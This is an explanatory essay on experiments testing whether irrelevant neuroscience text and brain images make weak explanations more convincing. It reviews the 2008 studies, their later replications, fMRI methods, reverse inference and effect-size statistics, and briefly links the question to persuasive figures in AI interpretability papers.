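# Do irrelevant neuroscience and brain images make weak explanations convincing? The experiments, their replications, and what they imply for AI interpretability

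## What the experiments measure and how to read their results

The seductive allure effect is the tendency of people without advanced training to prefer an explanation of human behaviour that mentions the brain, even when the mention doesn't help explain the behaviour. Experimental work on it began with two papers printed in 2008. Deena Skolnick Weisberg and her colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to written explanations. *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2007), which appeared online before it was printed, added pictures of brains to short science articles. Both teams reported higher ratings. Their general question was whether material that adds nothing to an argument makes readers think better of the argument.

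The neuroscience text in these experiments "adds nothing" in the sense that it mostly translates what the reader already knows into the vocabulary of neuroscience, as Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) describe it in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*. For example, a phrase about how people process faces became one about how the fusiform face area, a region of the brain, responds to faces. Expert neuroscientists agreed that the new wording did not explain why anything happened. McCabe and Castel's brain images likewise showed only what the article had already reported in words. A reader who judged the argument alone would give it the same score with or without the added text or image. Weisberg and colleagues discuss a possible criticism of the earlier experiments, which is that the extra words may improve an explanation in some way the experts missed.

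The same question arises in AI interpretability, which is research that tries to explain an AI model's behaviour, often from its internal parts. Its papers contain many figures, such as coloured maps of the words that most affected an output or diagrams of connected internal components. Such a figure appears to show the inner workings of a system that nobody can inspect by eye, and few readers can check whether it supports the paper's claim.

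### What a brain image shows

A brain image in these experiments is a picture of a brain with coloured areas marking measured activity. Most such pictures come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region are more active, they consume more oxygen, and nearby vessels deliver more blood than the extra consumption requires. The surplus lowers the amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin, the blood's oxygen carrier after it has given up its oxygen. This raises the scanner's signal, which is called the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured these changes in 40 people doing mental calculation. Where the BOLD signal rose, blood flow increased by 6.5%, oxygen consumption by 3.1%, and the signal itself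 by only 0.37%.

To turn this signal into a picture, the scanner first divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels, generally a few millimetres on a side. *Growing Pain for fMRI*, a feature in the journal *Science*, compares the method to watching people from a Cold War satellite, which can pick up only large-scale activity. Researchers typically record the signal from each voxel during a task and during a comparison condition, subtract one from the other, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would easily produce. Software then colours the voxels that pass the test over an anatomical scan. A bright patch therefore marks a place where the signal differed enough between the two conditions to pass a threshold, though the uncoloured tissue around it was active too.

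The researcher chooses that threshold. Triple Canopy's *Semblance of Fact* prints pairs of images of its author's brain, taken at the same moment of the same task, that differ only in how strict the threshold is. False positives also increase with the number of tests. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to 40,000 voxels where nothing is happening, will colour about 2,000 of them. Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, call the multiple-testing problem "staggering" and set out methods that limit false positives. A reader who sees only the picture cannot tell which method the researchers used, or whether the map shows one person or a group average.

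Researchers still dispute how closely the BOLD signal follows the activity of neurons. Epp and colleagues found that in about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen consumption had moved in the opposite direction. The mismatch was especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions where the signal tends to fall during demanding tasks. *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron responses in human association cortex* (2025) reports closer agreement, based on scans combined with electrodes inside human brains. In two neighbouring areas, the signal rose where neurons fired more and fell where they fired less. The two results are compatible if the link between blood and neurons varies from region to region, but a coloured patch on a brain image doesn't show whether the signal matches neural activity in that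 region.

Even a perfect map of neural activity would not settle what a person was thinking. Reverse inference is reasoning from an active brain area back to a mental process. Andy's Brain Book's *Reverse Inference* gives the example of a cluster of activity in the right motor cortex. Most specialists would guess, correctly in this case, that the person was moving a hand or some fingers, but other conditions could produce the same cluster. Forward inference starts with a known task and infers the function of the area that responds. Most specialists have regarded it as safer. In the talk announced in UC Irvine's *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (2025), however, the philosopher Adina Roskies argues that critics are too hard on reverse inference and that forward inference has deeper problems than they have recognised.

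In *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?* (2007), Roskies argued that brain images might mislead because people are liable to treat them like photographs of brain activity and give them the same authority, although the way researchers produce the images seriously undermines the comparison. According to a 2013 commentary on the website of the radio station KNKX, a brain image is therefore arguably no closer to the brain, as evidence, than a bar graph. This is why several experimenters chose bar graphs as their comparison. Both formats can show the same result, so any difference in readers' ratings has to come from the format.

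### The suspicion before 2008

Worries about persuasion grew with press coverage. Beck (2010) cites a count by the bioethicist Eric Racine and two colleagues, in which newspaper and magazine reports on fMRI grew exponentially from two in 1994. In 2005 the same three researchers introduced the term "neuro-realism" for coverage in which a brain scan makes a phenomenon seem real or objective without further question. One of their examples, which Bownds (2007) recounts, was a *Boston Globe* article about high-fat foods activating reward centres in the brain, although people already knew that they enjoy fatty food. In a follow-up, Racine, Bar-Ilan and Illes (2006), in *Brain Imaging*, coded 132 press articles published between 1994 and 2004. They classed 79% as uncritical, a category that ranged from optimistic to neutral, and found that 67% didn't explain how fMRI works.

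The anthropologist Joseph Dumit had reached a similar suspicion by studying brain images, mostly from positron emission tomography (PET), an older technique that tracks a radioactive tracer. *Picturing Personhood* (Dumit, 2004) describes a 1983 page of *Vogue* with three coloured ovals labelled "normal", "schizo" and "depressed". Someone who looked at the ovals without reading the article could conclude that there are three kinds of brain and so three kinds of person, although no known biological marker identified either illness. Dumit's separate article, *Objective Brains, Prejudicial Images*, extended the worry to courtrooms. By 2008 the idea was nearly a commonplace, and *Look Again* (Hook and Farah, 2013) lists more than a dozen earlier remarks by scientists and journalists calling brain imaging "seductive", "dazzling" or "alluring". None of this was evidence about readers, because Racine's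 team had coded articles, Dumit had interpreted images, and neither had compared what people believe with and without the picture.

Psychologists, meanwhile, had good evidence that people judge explanations poorly. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Waytz, 2017) gives the example of a refrigerator. Most people would say they know how one works, but few could explain it step by step. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a full causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation,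 and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell after people tried to explain the items. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One possible reason is that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how its parts produce the result. The question "how does this work?" can be about either. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) examines this confusion. Weisberg and colleagues list other weaknesses found in earlier research, including tendencies to prefer longer explanations and explanations that attach an empty label to the thing being explained. Irrelevant neuroscience could trigger several of these habits at once, since it adds length and technical names and looks like a mechanism.

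### Satisfaction, agreement and felt understanding

The experimenters asked readers for several different judgements, which summaries of this research often group together by saying that brain information makes claims "more convincing". A satisfaction rating measures how good or satisfying readers find an explanation. An agreement rating measures how far they accept the conclusion or the reasoning. McCabe and Castel, for instance, asked students how strongly they agreed that "the scientific reasoning in the article made sense", on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Felt understanding is how well readers think they understand the matter, which may differ from how well they do on a test of it.

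These judgements can change independently. A sentence about the brain may make an explanation of why teenagers sleep late seem richer without making a reader any more inclined to believe that school should start at ten. Another reader may accept a conclusion because of a brain scan while admitting to having understood none of it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* uses the term "illusion of understanding" only for learners who wrongly assume they have understood a topic. Identifying them requires a test as well as a measure of felt understanding, because a rise in felt understanding matched by an equal rise in test scores would be learning.

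Even when readers agree with a conclusion, they may accept it for reasons unrelated to the argument offered. Hook and Farah had readers rate, on separate 100-point scales, whether the reasoning made sense and whether the research was interesting, surprising, innovative and worthy of public money. A picture can make a study more interesting without making readers more likely to believe it.

### Designs, effect sizes and intervals

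In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one version of the material. In their first experiment, for example, Hook and Farah randomly assigned 180 people to brain scans, photographs or bar charts, and each person read three research descriptions, all with that type of picture. In a within-subjects design, each person sees several versions and can compare them, as in McCabe and Castel's first experiment, where every student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with neither.

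The within-subjects design is usually more sensitive because it compares each person with themselves, which removes the noise created by people who give generous scores to everything. Its weakness is that readers who see both versions may notice what differs and guess what the experimenter is looking for, or may use the contrast to decide on a score. Outside the laboratory, people mostly see one version of an article, which is closer to the between-subjects design. If a result appears only in the within-subjects design, it might be due to the greater sensitivity or to readers comparing the two versions, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

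Different experiments also use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a standardised effect size. The usual one, *d*, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their mean. A close relative, *g*, includes a small correction for small samples. Suppose that readers of a plain explanation give it an average of 3.0, readers of the version with irrelevant neuroscience give it 3.3, and the standard deviation in both groups is 1. Then

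*d* = (3.3 − 3.0) / 1 = 0.3.

If the effect is 0.3 and scores follow a bell curve, a random reader from the group with the higher average outscores a random reader from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a rough convention in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect of 0.3 would be too small to notice in any single reader, but it could still matter across a large readership.

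Small effects need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.3 at the conventional 5% significance level, a between-subjects experiment needs about 350 people. A within-subjects experiment needs only about 90 if each person's two scores correlate at 0.5. Effect sizes from the two designs may not be comparable, because some researchers divide a within-subjects difference by the spread of the individual scores, while others divide it by the spread of the differences between each person's scores. If the two scores correlate at 0.8, an effect of 0.3 by the first method is 0.47 by the second.

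A confidence interval shows the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of people. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. With 100 readers in each group, the interval for the invented result is roughly 0.02 to 0.58, so the true effect could be almost nothing or above medium. With 1,000 in each group, the interval narrows to between 0.21 and 0.39. The interval's width matters most when a study reports no effect. An estimate near zero with an interval from −0.05 to 0.10 is good evidence that any effect is tiny, whereas an interval from −0.30 to 0.40 provides little evidence either way.

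A meta-analysis pools many studies, and its confidence interval covers only the average effect across them. The true effect may vary with the readers, the materials and the question asked. The prediction interval accounts for this variation by giving the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study is likely to fall. Suppose a meta-analysis finds an average effect of 0.3 with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.4, and the true effects of the individual studies vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The prediction interval then runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. The average effect is clearly above zero, but a new experiment could study a situation in which the effect is absent or slightly reversed.

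## 2008: the two studies that reported the effect

Weisberg, Keil, Goodstein and colleagues (2008) reported the text experiments in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, the paper that gave the effect its name. For each of 18 psychology findings, they wrote a good explanation and a bad one, each with and without irrelevant neuroscience. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while the bad ones were circular and only restated it. Participants rated how satisfying the explanations were on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3.

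### A worked example: the curse of knowledge

Psychologists call one of the 18 findings the curse of knowledge. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) reprint the item, lightly edited, in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Researchers listed facts that about half of people knew. They asked participants which facts they knew, and then what percentage of other people would know them. Participants who knew a fact overestimated how many others knew it. For example, someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might say that 80% of people know it, when 50% do.

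The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. This accounts for the direction of the error, because people who project their knowledge will overestimate what others know. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, and are much better at judging what they know themselves. That leaves the cause of the mistakes unexplained.

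The versions with neuroscience added the same claim to both explanations, that brain scans indicate the curse happens because of frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. The claim names a place in the brain and a mental ability that the task obviously required, since participants had to report what they knew. It doesn't explain why knowing something should raise a person's guess of how many others know it, so the bad explanation is still just as circular. But the claim contains the word "because", so a reader who isn't following closely could mistake it for the missing cause.

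### What the novices did

The first participants were 81 people with an average age of 20, whom the researchers treated as novices. Each rated both good and bad explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without it. Without neuroscience, good explanations averaged 0.86 and bad ones −0.73. With it, good explanations averaged 0.90 and bad ones 0.16. The added text barely changed the ratings of good explanations, but it raised those of the bad ones, which were circular, by 0.89 points, from well below the midpoint of the scale to just above it. The gap between good and bad shrank from 1.59 points to 0.74.

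The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, thought it impossible to tell whether a change of about one point on a seven-point scale is a lot or a little. One way to judge is to compare it with the effect of a real explanation in the same experiment. Replacing a circular restatement with a real explanation raised the novices' ratings by 1.59 points, and adding irrelevant neuroscience to the bad explanations raised their ratings by more than half that amount. The effect also looks large when standardised. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, later gave the bad explanations to new online samples, in which individual scores had a standard deviation of about one point. If the original novices' scores varied as much, the increase from neuroscience corresponds to a *d* of about 0.9, above Cohen's threshold for a large effect.

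That figure probably overstates the true effect. With about 40 people in each condition, a comparison has an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the true difference is above 0.6 standard deviations. Small studies that report a significant result therefore tend to be ones in which chance inflated the effect. The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant neuroscience can raise novices' ratings of circular explanations, but it gives a poor estimate of how much. The added text also made the explanations longer, so the length, rather than the neuroscience, may have raised the ratings. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested this possibility.

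When the explanations included neuroscience, novices still preferred the good ones to the bad ones by 0.74 points. They rated only how satisfying they found each explanation, not how far they believed it. Some summaries overstate these results. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, a later article about the same effect, for example, reports that non-experts found good and bad explanations equally believable and satisfying when neuroscience was present.

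### What the students and experts did

The second group was 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class, who rated explanations before and after the course. Because the group was so small, each student saw explanations both with and without neuroscience. The students rated explanations with irrelevant neuroscience higher both times, so the course did not remove the effect.

The 48 experts, mostly graduate students, reacted differently. Irrelevant neuroscience did not improve their opinion of bad explanations, and it lowered their average rating of good ones from 0.41 to −0.22. Perhaps they recognised that the neuroscience added nothing and rated the explanations lower for including it. This result is the main reason people often say that expertise protects against the effect.

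The expert groups were too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. If the researchers divided the experts equally, 24 saw neuroscience and 24 did not, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true *d* is at least about 0.8. Even if both groups had given bad explanations the same average rating, the 95% confidence interval for *d* would have run from about −0.6 to 0.6. The experts may have been unaffected, or they may have had a medium-sized version of the novices' reaction that the experiment missed. Their lower ratings for good explanations with neuroscience are firmer evidence, because the researchers did find a difference there.

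The student experiment had no comparison group that skipped the course, and with only 22 students it could have missed a fairly large fall in the effect between the two tests. The course may therefore have reduced the students' liking for irrelevant neuroscience without removing it.

Comparing the three groups with each other is harder still. As Väth and colleagues note, the original researchers analyzed each group separately. Finding a significant effect among novices but not among experts doesn't show that the two groups differ, because that difference needs its own test. Neuroskeptic also observes that the experts were on average 27 years old, against 20 for the other two groups, and that readers cannot tell who the novices were or how the researchers recruited them. Age, general education or practice in reading research could each have produced the same pattern, instead of knowledge of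 neuroscience.

A classroom exercise in Göttingen shows how much results can vary between small samples. Väth and colleagues report that one of them, Julia Fischer, has given the curse-of-knowledge item to biology and biochemistry undergraduates since 2008, as part of a lecture on good scientific practice. Each student rates one of the four explanations from −2 to +2, and Fischer then shows the class its results beside the original ones. The two often differed. Across 887 students, the good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one averaged −0.04 without and 0.07 with. Adding neuroscience thus lowered ratings of the good explanation and barely raised those of the bad one, which is closer to how Weisberg's experts responded than to how the novices did. A clear preference for the good explanation without neuroscience emerged only after about 400 students.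 Results from single classes, such as one of 62 students in 2014 and one of 48 in 2019, differed considerably.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the 2008 experiments, because each Göttingen student gave only one rating, while Weisberg's participants each rated many explanations, and averaging many ratings cancels much of the noise. Weisberg's team also reported that people responded fairly consistently across the 18 items (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.79). Still, a result for the average of 18 items need not hold for each item, and it did not hold for the one tested in Göttingen.

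### McCabe and Castel's three experiments

McCabe and Castel tested brain images rather than text. Their participants were all undergraduates and answered on the same four-point agreement scale. The comparison and the question changed between experiments.

| Material | Students | Brain image compared with | Design | Main question | Reported effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fictitious articles | 156 | Bar graph, no image | Within-subjects | Did the scientific reasoning make sense? | 0.26 |
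| Two of the same articles | 128 | Topographic map | Within-subjects | Did the scientific reasoning make sense? | 0.20 |
| A real BBC article | 108 | No image | Between-subjects | Can brain imaging be used as a lie detector? | 0.40 |

The fictitious articles were about 300 words long. Their titles linked watching television to mathematical ability, meditation to creative thought and video games to attention, and all three articles contained conclusions their data did not support. Students rated the reasoning higher when an article had a brain image than when it had a bar graph (p = 0.004) or only text (p = 0.02). The bar graph gave no advantage over text alone.

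The students also rated how well written each article was. Articles scored 2.92 with a brain image, 2.90 with a bar graph and 2.77 with neither, so either kind of picture made the writing seem better. Only the brain image, though, made the reasoning seem sounder. This difference is the paper's best evidence that brain images have an influence beyond the general benefit of an illustration.

McCabe and Castel called the two formats "informationally equivalent", meaning that readers could infer the same information from either, but the match wasn't perfect. In the television article, the bar graph showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe for each task, while the brain image showed where in the lobe the activity was and what shape it had. Since the article's argument depended on the two tasks producing similar activity, similar patches in similar places supported it slightly more than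 two bars of similar height. A careful reader could have scored the brain-image version slightly higher for that reason alone.

The experiment with 128 students tested another explanation, that any complicated colour picture would have had the same effect. McCabe and Castel compared the brain image with a topographic map, a coloured diagram of brain activity that is about as complex but harder to recognise as a brain. Articles with the brain image again received higher ratings for reasoning, but the difference was small, with t(127) = 1.85. This falls short of significance at the 5% level in an ordinary two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction (*p* = 0.07), but passes in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (*p* = 0.03). One-tailed tests are legitimate when researchers choose them before seeing the data, but McCabe and Castel did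 not mention using one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the idea that visual complexity was responsible.

For the last experiment, McCabe and Castel used a BBC article called "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", about a study that *Nature* had covered. They judged that the article contained no errors of reasoning. Half the students saw it with a brain image. Independently, half saw a version that ended with an expert criticizing the idea that brain imaging could detect real criminals. Students who saw the image agreed more strongly that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector (p = 0.03). According to Michael and colleagues, the difference was 0.26 points, equivalent to about one student in four moving up one step on the scale. With 54 students in each group, the 95% interval around the effect size of 0.40 runs from about 0.02 to 0.78.

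Michael and colleagues obtained the raw data behind this result and found that the image had a larger effect among students who read the version with criticism (0.56, significant) than among those who read the version without it (0.31, not significant). This is odd, because one would expect an expert's doubts to weaken the picture's influence. The difference may well be due to chance, since each of the four conditions had about 27 students, and McCabe and Castel's own test found no interaction between image and criticism.

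The image did not change ratings of the title in either experiment that included them. In the experiment with fictitious articles, the average ratings of how well the title described the results were all between 2.55 and 2.60. In the one with the BBC article, expert criticism reduced agreement that the title was a good summary from 2.41 to 2.07, but the image had no effect. So the image did not raise students' ratings of everything they read. But the title "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals" is close in meaning to the conclusion about lie detection, and an image that made readers more credulous might have affected ratings of both. One question was about whether a title fits an article and the other about whether a claim is true, which may be enough to explain why the image affected only the second.

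### What was wrong with the television article

The television article argued that watching television improves mathematical skills because watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Even if the two activities did share a mental process, practising one wouldn't necessarily improve the other, just as walking to work doesn't make people better at scoring goals in football, though both use the legs.

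The article's assumption of a shared process was also unjustified, because it relied on a reverse inference from temporal-lobe activity. McCabe and Castel took their account of this error from Poldrack's 2006 paper, *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* In the usual form of the argument, as Poldrack describes it, researchers observe that a brain area was active during a task and that, in other studies, the same area was active when people used a certain mental process. They conclude that people must have used that process during this task. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Rain makes grass wet, but wet grass doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have turned on a sprinkler. The conclusion about the mental process would follow only if the brain area were never active without it.

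An argument can be invalid and still provide some evidence, and Poldrack calculated how much. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and chose a cube 20 mm wide in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that researchers associate with language. The cube was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 that did not, or 8.5%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, converts these rates into the probability that a task involved language, given that the cube was active. If language was as likely as not beforehand, then

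P(language | active) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69.

Seeing the activity raises the probability from 50% to 69%. This multiplies the odds by about 2.3, a number called the Bayes factor, and by a common convention a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence. If the probability was only 20% beforehand, the same activity raises it to about 36%. Poldrack points out that low starting probabilities are typical, because researchers mostly use reverse inference when the task didn't directly manipulate the process they have in mind.

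The size of the region also matters. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide in the same place and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. The temporal lobe is very large and contributes to hearing, memory and language, among other things, so activity somewhere inside it is poor evidence for any particular process. Smaller structures have the same problem. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on a portable method of brain imaging, gives the example of the amygdala, which reliably responds to pictures of frightened faces but also to learning, surprise and attention.

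In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish a weak use of reverse inference, in which brain activity suggests a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong use, in which it gives a reason to accept the hypothesis. A scientist who noticed that watching television and doing arithmetic activated the same small brain area could reasonably test whether television helps with arithmetic. The fictitious article claimed that it does, without such a test.

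Published researchers have made the same mistake as the students who thought the article's reasoning made sense. Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference in published research and included his own papers. In one study he cites, rats showed more activity in the striatum, a region that responds to reward, while suckling their pups than after receiving cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Spotting a reverse inference takes some knowledge of what else a brain area does, whereas anyone could in principle spot a circular explanation by comparing it with the finding it is meant to explain. McCabe and Castel were therefore testing students on a mistake that most of them had little chance of recognising, with or without a picture.

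### How far the two studies agree

The experiments in the two papers differed in nearly every respect, although readers have often treated them as demonstrations of the same effect. Weisberg's team varied the text of explanations and measured how satisfying participants found them. Participants saw no pictures, though some of the added text, as in the curse-of-knowledge item, mentioned brain scans. McCabe and Castel varied the pictures and measured how much participants agreed with either the reasoning or the conclusion.

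The two studies also used different baselines. As Michael and colleagues point out, Weisberg's team compared explanations that mentioned the brain with explanations that did not, whereas McCabe and Castel added an image to articles that were already full of neuroscience. The television article, for example, reported temporal-lobe activity in every version. If neuroscience text impresses people, the articles without images already had that advantage, which left less room for an image to add to it. McCabe and Castel gave a similar reason for their modest effect sizes, suggesting that students had seen so many brain images in the press that this affected their ratings even of articles without one.

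McCabe and Castel also noted a contrast between their results and Weisberg's. Irrelevant neuroscience had helped only bad explanations among Weisberg's novices, but brain images seemed to help articles both with and without errors. McCabe and Castel speculated that text affects people's conscious deliberation about an explanation, while pictures affect something less deliberate. The contrast is too weak to support that idea. Weisberg's team had the same people rate good and bad explanations of the same kind of finding, but McCabe and Castel never varied the quality of the reasoning within an experiment. Their articles with errors differed from their article without errors in topic, length, design and question, so a similar result in both cannot show that quality made no difference.

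Neither paper confirms the other, because the text experiments did not measure whether readers accepted a conclusion. In 2008, the claim that pictures of brains make people believe things depended on a single experiment, the one McCabe and Castel ran with the BBC article. It was the only one of their three that tested whether readers accepted a conclusion. Later researchers mostly failed to repeat its result.

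### How the image finding grew in the retelling

A press release exaggerated the findings before the paper was in print. McCabe and Castel published the paper online in September 2007, and on 1 October Colorado State University (2007) issued a release headlined "Brain Images Make Cognitive Research More Believable". According to the release, students agreed more with an article's conclusions when it came with a brain image than with a bar graph or no image. No experiment had found that. Only the experiment with fictitious articles used a bar graph, and it asked about the articles' reasoning. Only the experiment with the BBC article asked about a conclusion. The release merged these limited results into one stronger claim. In the same release, McCabe said he hoped the findings would get people to think more before making sensational claims from brain imaging.

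In May 2008 the website Neuroscience For Kids ran the story under the headline *Brain Scans Make Data More Believable*. The text was more careful than the headline and said that readers were more confident in the science behind the work. Other coverage was less careful, such as Scientific American's *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion*, which said the paper showed that brain images "could be used to deceive". McCabe and Castel did put brain images beside unsupported claims, but the images were not false, and students who saw no image read the same claims.

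Michael and colleagues thought that McCabe and Castel had not overstated their findings but that others had, and they collected examples from academic journals. An article in a medical journal described brain images as "extremely misleading", and one in a journal on social issues described people as "too easily convinced". Writers in an education journal claimed that brain images make educators and scientists more likely to believe statements, although McCabe and Castel's participants were all undergraduates. By the end of 2012, other publications were citing McCabe and Castel's paper nearly 40 times a year.

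Hook and Farah found that critics had also used the result to support some sweeping attacks on brain imaging as a field, including a comparison of brain scans to religious icons. The average difference was a quarter of a point on a four-point scale, which is weak support for that comparison.

Some accounts also overstate how alike the three experiments were. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *The Replication Crisis* describes the results as "consistent", with students rating the reasoning higher in all three whenever a brain image was present. Hook and Farah, who had set out to test the claim and came to doubt it, summarised the paper in almost the same way. But students in the experiment with the BBC article did not rate the reasoning. The summary also leaves out that the comparison with topographic maps gave a borderline result and that ratings of the titles did not change.

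Writers also conflated the two 2008 papers, citing Weisberg's experiments as evidence that brain images make explanations more convincing, even though her participants saw no images. In 2024, Väth and colleagues, whose own study concerned only text, still described the effect as covering both neuroscience explanations and brain imagery.

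## 2011 to 2016: attempts to repeat the brain-image effect

In an essay that began circulating in late 2012, Martha Farah and Cayce Hook objected that McCabe and Castel's brain image gave readers slightly better evidence than the bar graph did. They made the same objection to the comparison with the topographic map, which estimated activity across the head from 21 scalp electrodes and so located it less precisely than fMRI does.

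The objection doesn't affect the experiment with the BBC article, in which half the students saw no picture. Michael and colleagues point out that the image in that experiment gave no information about whether the article's conclusion was correct. The experiment also produced McCabe and Castel's largest effect, and it became the main target for replication. Before 2013, Hook and Farah could find only two published follow-ups on how brain images affect ratings of scientific reasoning.

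### Two early follow-ups

Keehner, Mayberry and Fischer (2011), in *Different clues from different views*, tested whether some kinds of brain image impress readers more than others. They used a whole brain, an "inflated" brain with its folds smoothed out, a cross-section, a transparent "glass" brain and a topographic map. A group of 31 non-experts rated the images for qualities such as realism and complexity. Another 122 novices then read five fictitious neuroscience articles, each with a different image.

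According to Hook and Farah, Keehner's team tested whether the images' complexity, realism, familiarity or three-dimensionality affected how readers judged the reasoning. Only three-dimensionality had a significant effect, and only without a correction for the number of tests. Four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. The study also had no condition without a brain image, so it could not show whether any of the five images made the reasoning more convincing than it would have been without one. Even so, *Decision making with visualizations*, a 2018 review, cites Keehner's study to illustrate its claim that people unconsciously take high-quality scientific images as a sign of high-quality science.

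In *Persuasive images in popular science*, Gruber and Dickerson (2012) gave each of 183 undergraduates one of four versions of a fake news story, "Scientists Can Reconstruct Our Dreams". According to Neurocritic (2012), in *The Not So Seductive Allure of Colorful Brain Images*, one version had an fMRI image, one had a fantastical picture of a human head against a swirling background, one had a still from the science-fiction film *Minority Report*, and one had no picture. Students rated the story's reasoning, credibility and authority, and none of the ratings differed significantly between versions.

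This result is weak evidence against an effect because each version had only about 46 students. Even if two groups had given identical average ratings, the 95% interval for *d* would have been about −0.4 to 0.4, which includes all three effects McCabe and Castel had reported.

### Hook and Farah's three experiments

Hook and Farah ran three experiments with 988 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked whether brain images add credibility and whether, as critics often complain, the images attract undeserved interest and funding. They also tested the psychologist Paul Bloom's suggestion that people are startled to see brain activity during thought because they intuitively think of themselves as nonphysical. If Bloom was right, brain images should have the most influence on dualists, who believe that the mind is separate from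 the body, so each participant completed a questionnaire on dualism.

The first experiment used short fictional descriptions of research. In the other two, Hook and Farah used real news stories about more emotional subjects, such as bullies who enjoy other people's pain and babies' appeal to adults. They also replaced the question about reasoning with one about each story's conclusion, to match McCabe and Castel's experiment with the BBC article. The table gives the average ratings for credibility and interest.

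| Experiment | People | Question | Scale | Brain scan | Photograph | Bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | Reasoning makes sense | 0–100 | 77.6 | 71.8 | 74.6 |
| 1 | 180 | Research is interesting | 0–100 | 78.1 | 70.4 | 69.7 |
| 2 | 194 | Agree with conclusion | 1–5 | 3.75 | 3.80 | – |
| 2 | 194 | Research is interesting | 1–5 | 3.60 | 3.46 | – |
| 3 | 614 | Agree with conclusion | 1–5 | 3.72 | 3.74 | 3.67 |
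| 3 | 614 | Research is interesting | 1–5 | 3.65 | 3.61 | 3.64 |

In the first experiment, readers found research with brain scans more interesting than research with photographs or bar charts. They also thought it more innovative and more worthy of public money than research with bar charts, but not more so than research with photographs. Their ratings of the reasoning did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.19). This is weak evidence against an effect, because descriptions with scans scored 5.8 points higher on reasoning than those with photographs (*d* of about 0.3, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 0.7).

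In the two later experiments, the advantage in interest was not significant, and scans had no significant effect on any other rating. In the largest experiment, the difference in agreement between scans and photographs was a *d* of about −0.03, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.17. McCabe and Castel's effect of 0.40 is well outside that range. Farah told Munoz, who wrote about the study for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, that she and Hook were "reassured" about the public on this one question.

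Belief in dualism made no difference to the effect of the images in any of the experiments. But in the two experiments with news stories, dualists agreed less with the conclusions than physicalists (who believe that the mind is entirely physical) did, whichever picture they saw.

Every participant in the three experiments saw a picture, so the results show that brain scans are no more persuasive than photographs or charts. They don't show whether a scan is more persuasive than no picture, the comparison McCabe and Castel made with the BBC article. Hook and Farah's texts also contained no errors of reasoning, unlike McCabe and Castel's fictitious articles. If brain images mainly help readers overlook bad arguments, these experiments would not have detected that effect.

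### Ten repetitions of the BBC experiment

Michael and colleagues did compare a brain image with no image. They had tried to build on McCabe and Castel's finding, had trouble reproducing it, and decided to measure it more precisely. Alan Castel gave them his materials. Across ten experiments, 1,971 people read the BBC article "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals" with or without the brain image, then rated on the original four-point scale how strongly they agreed that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector. The researchers told participants that the study was about visual and verbal learning styles, which made its real purpose harder to guess.

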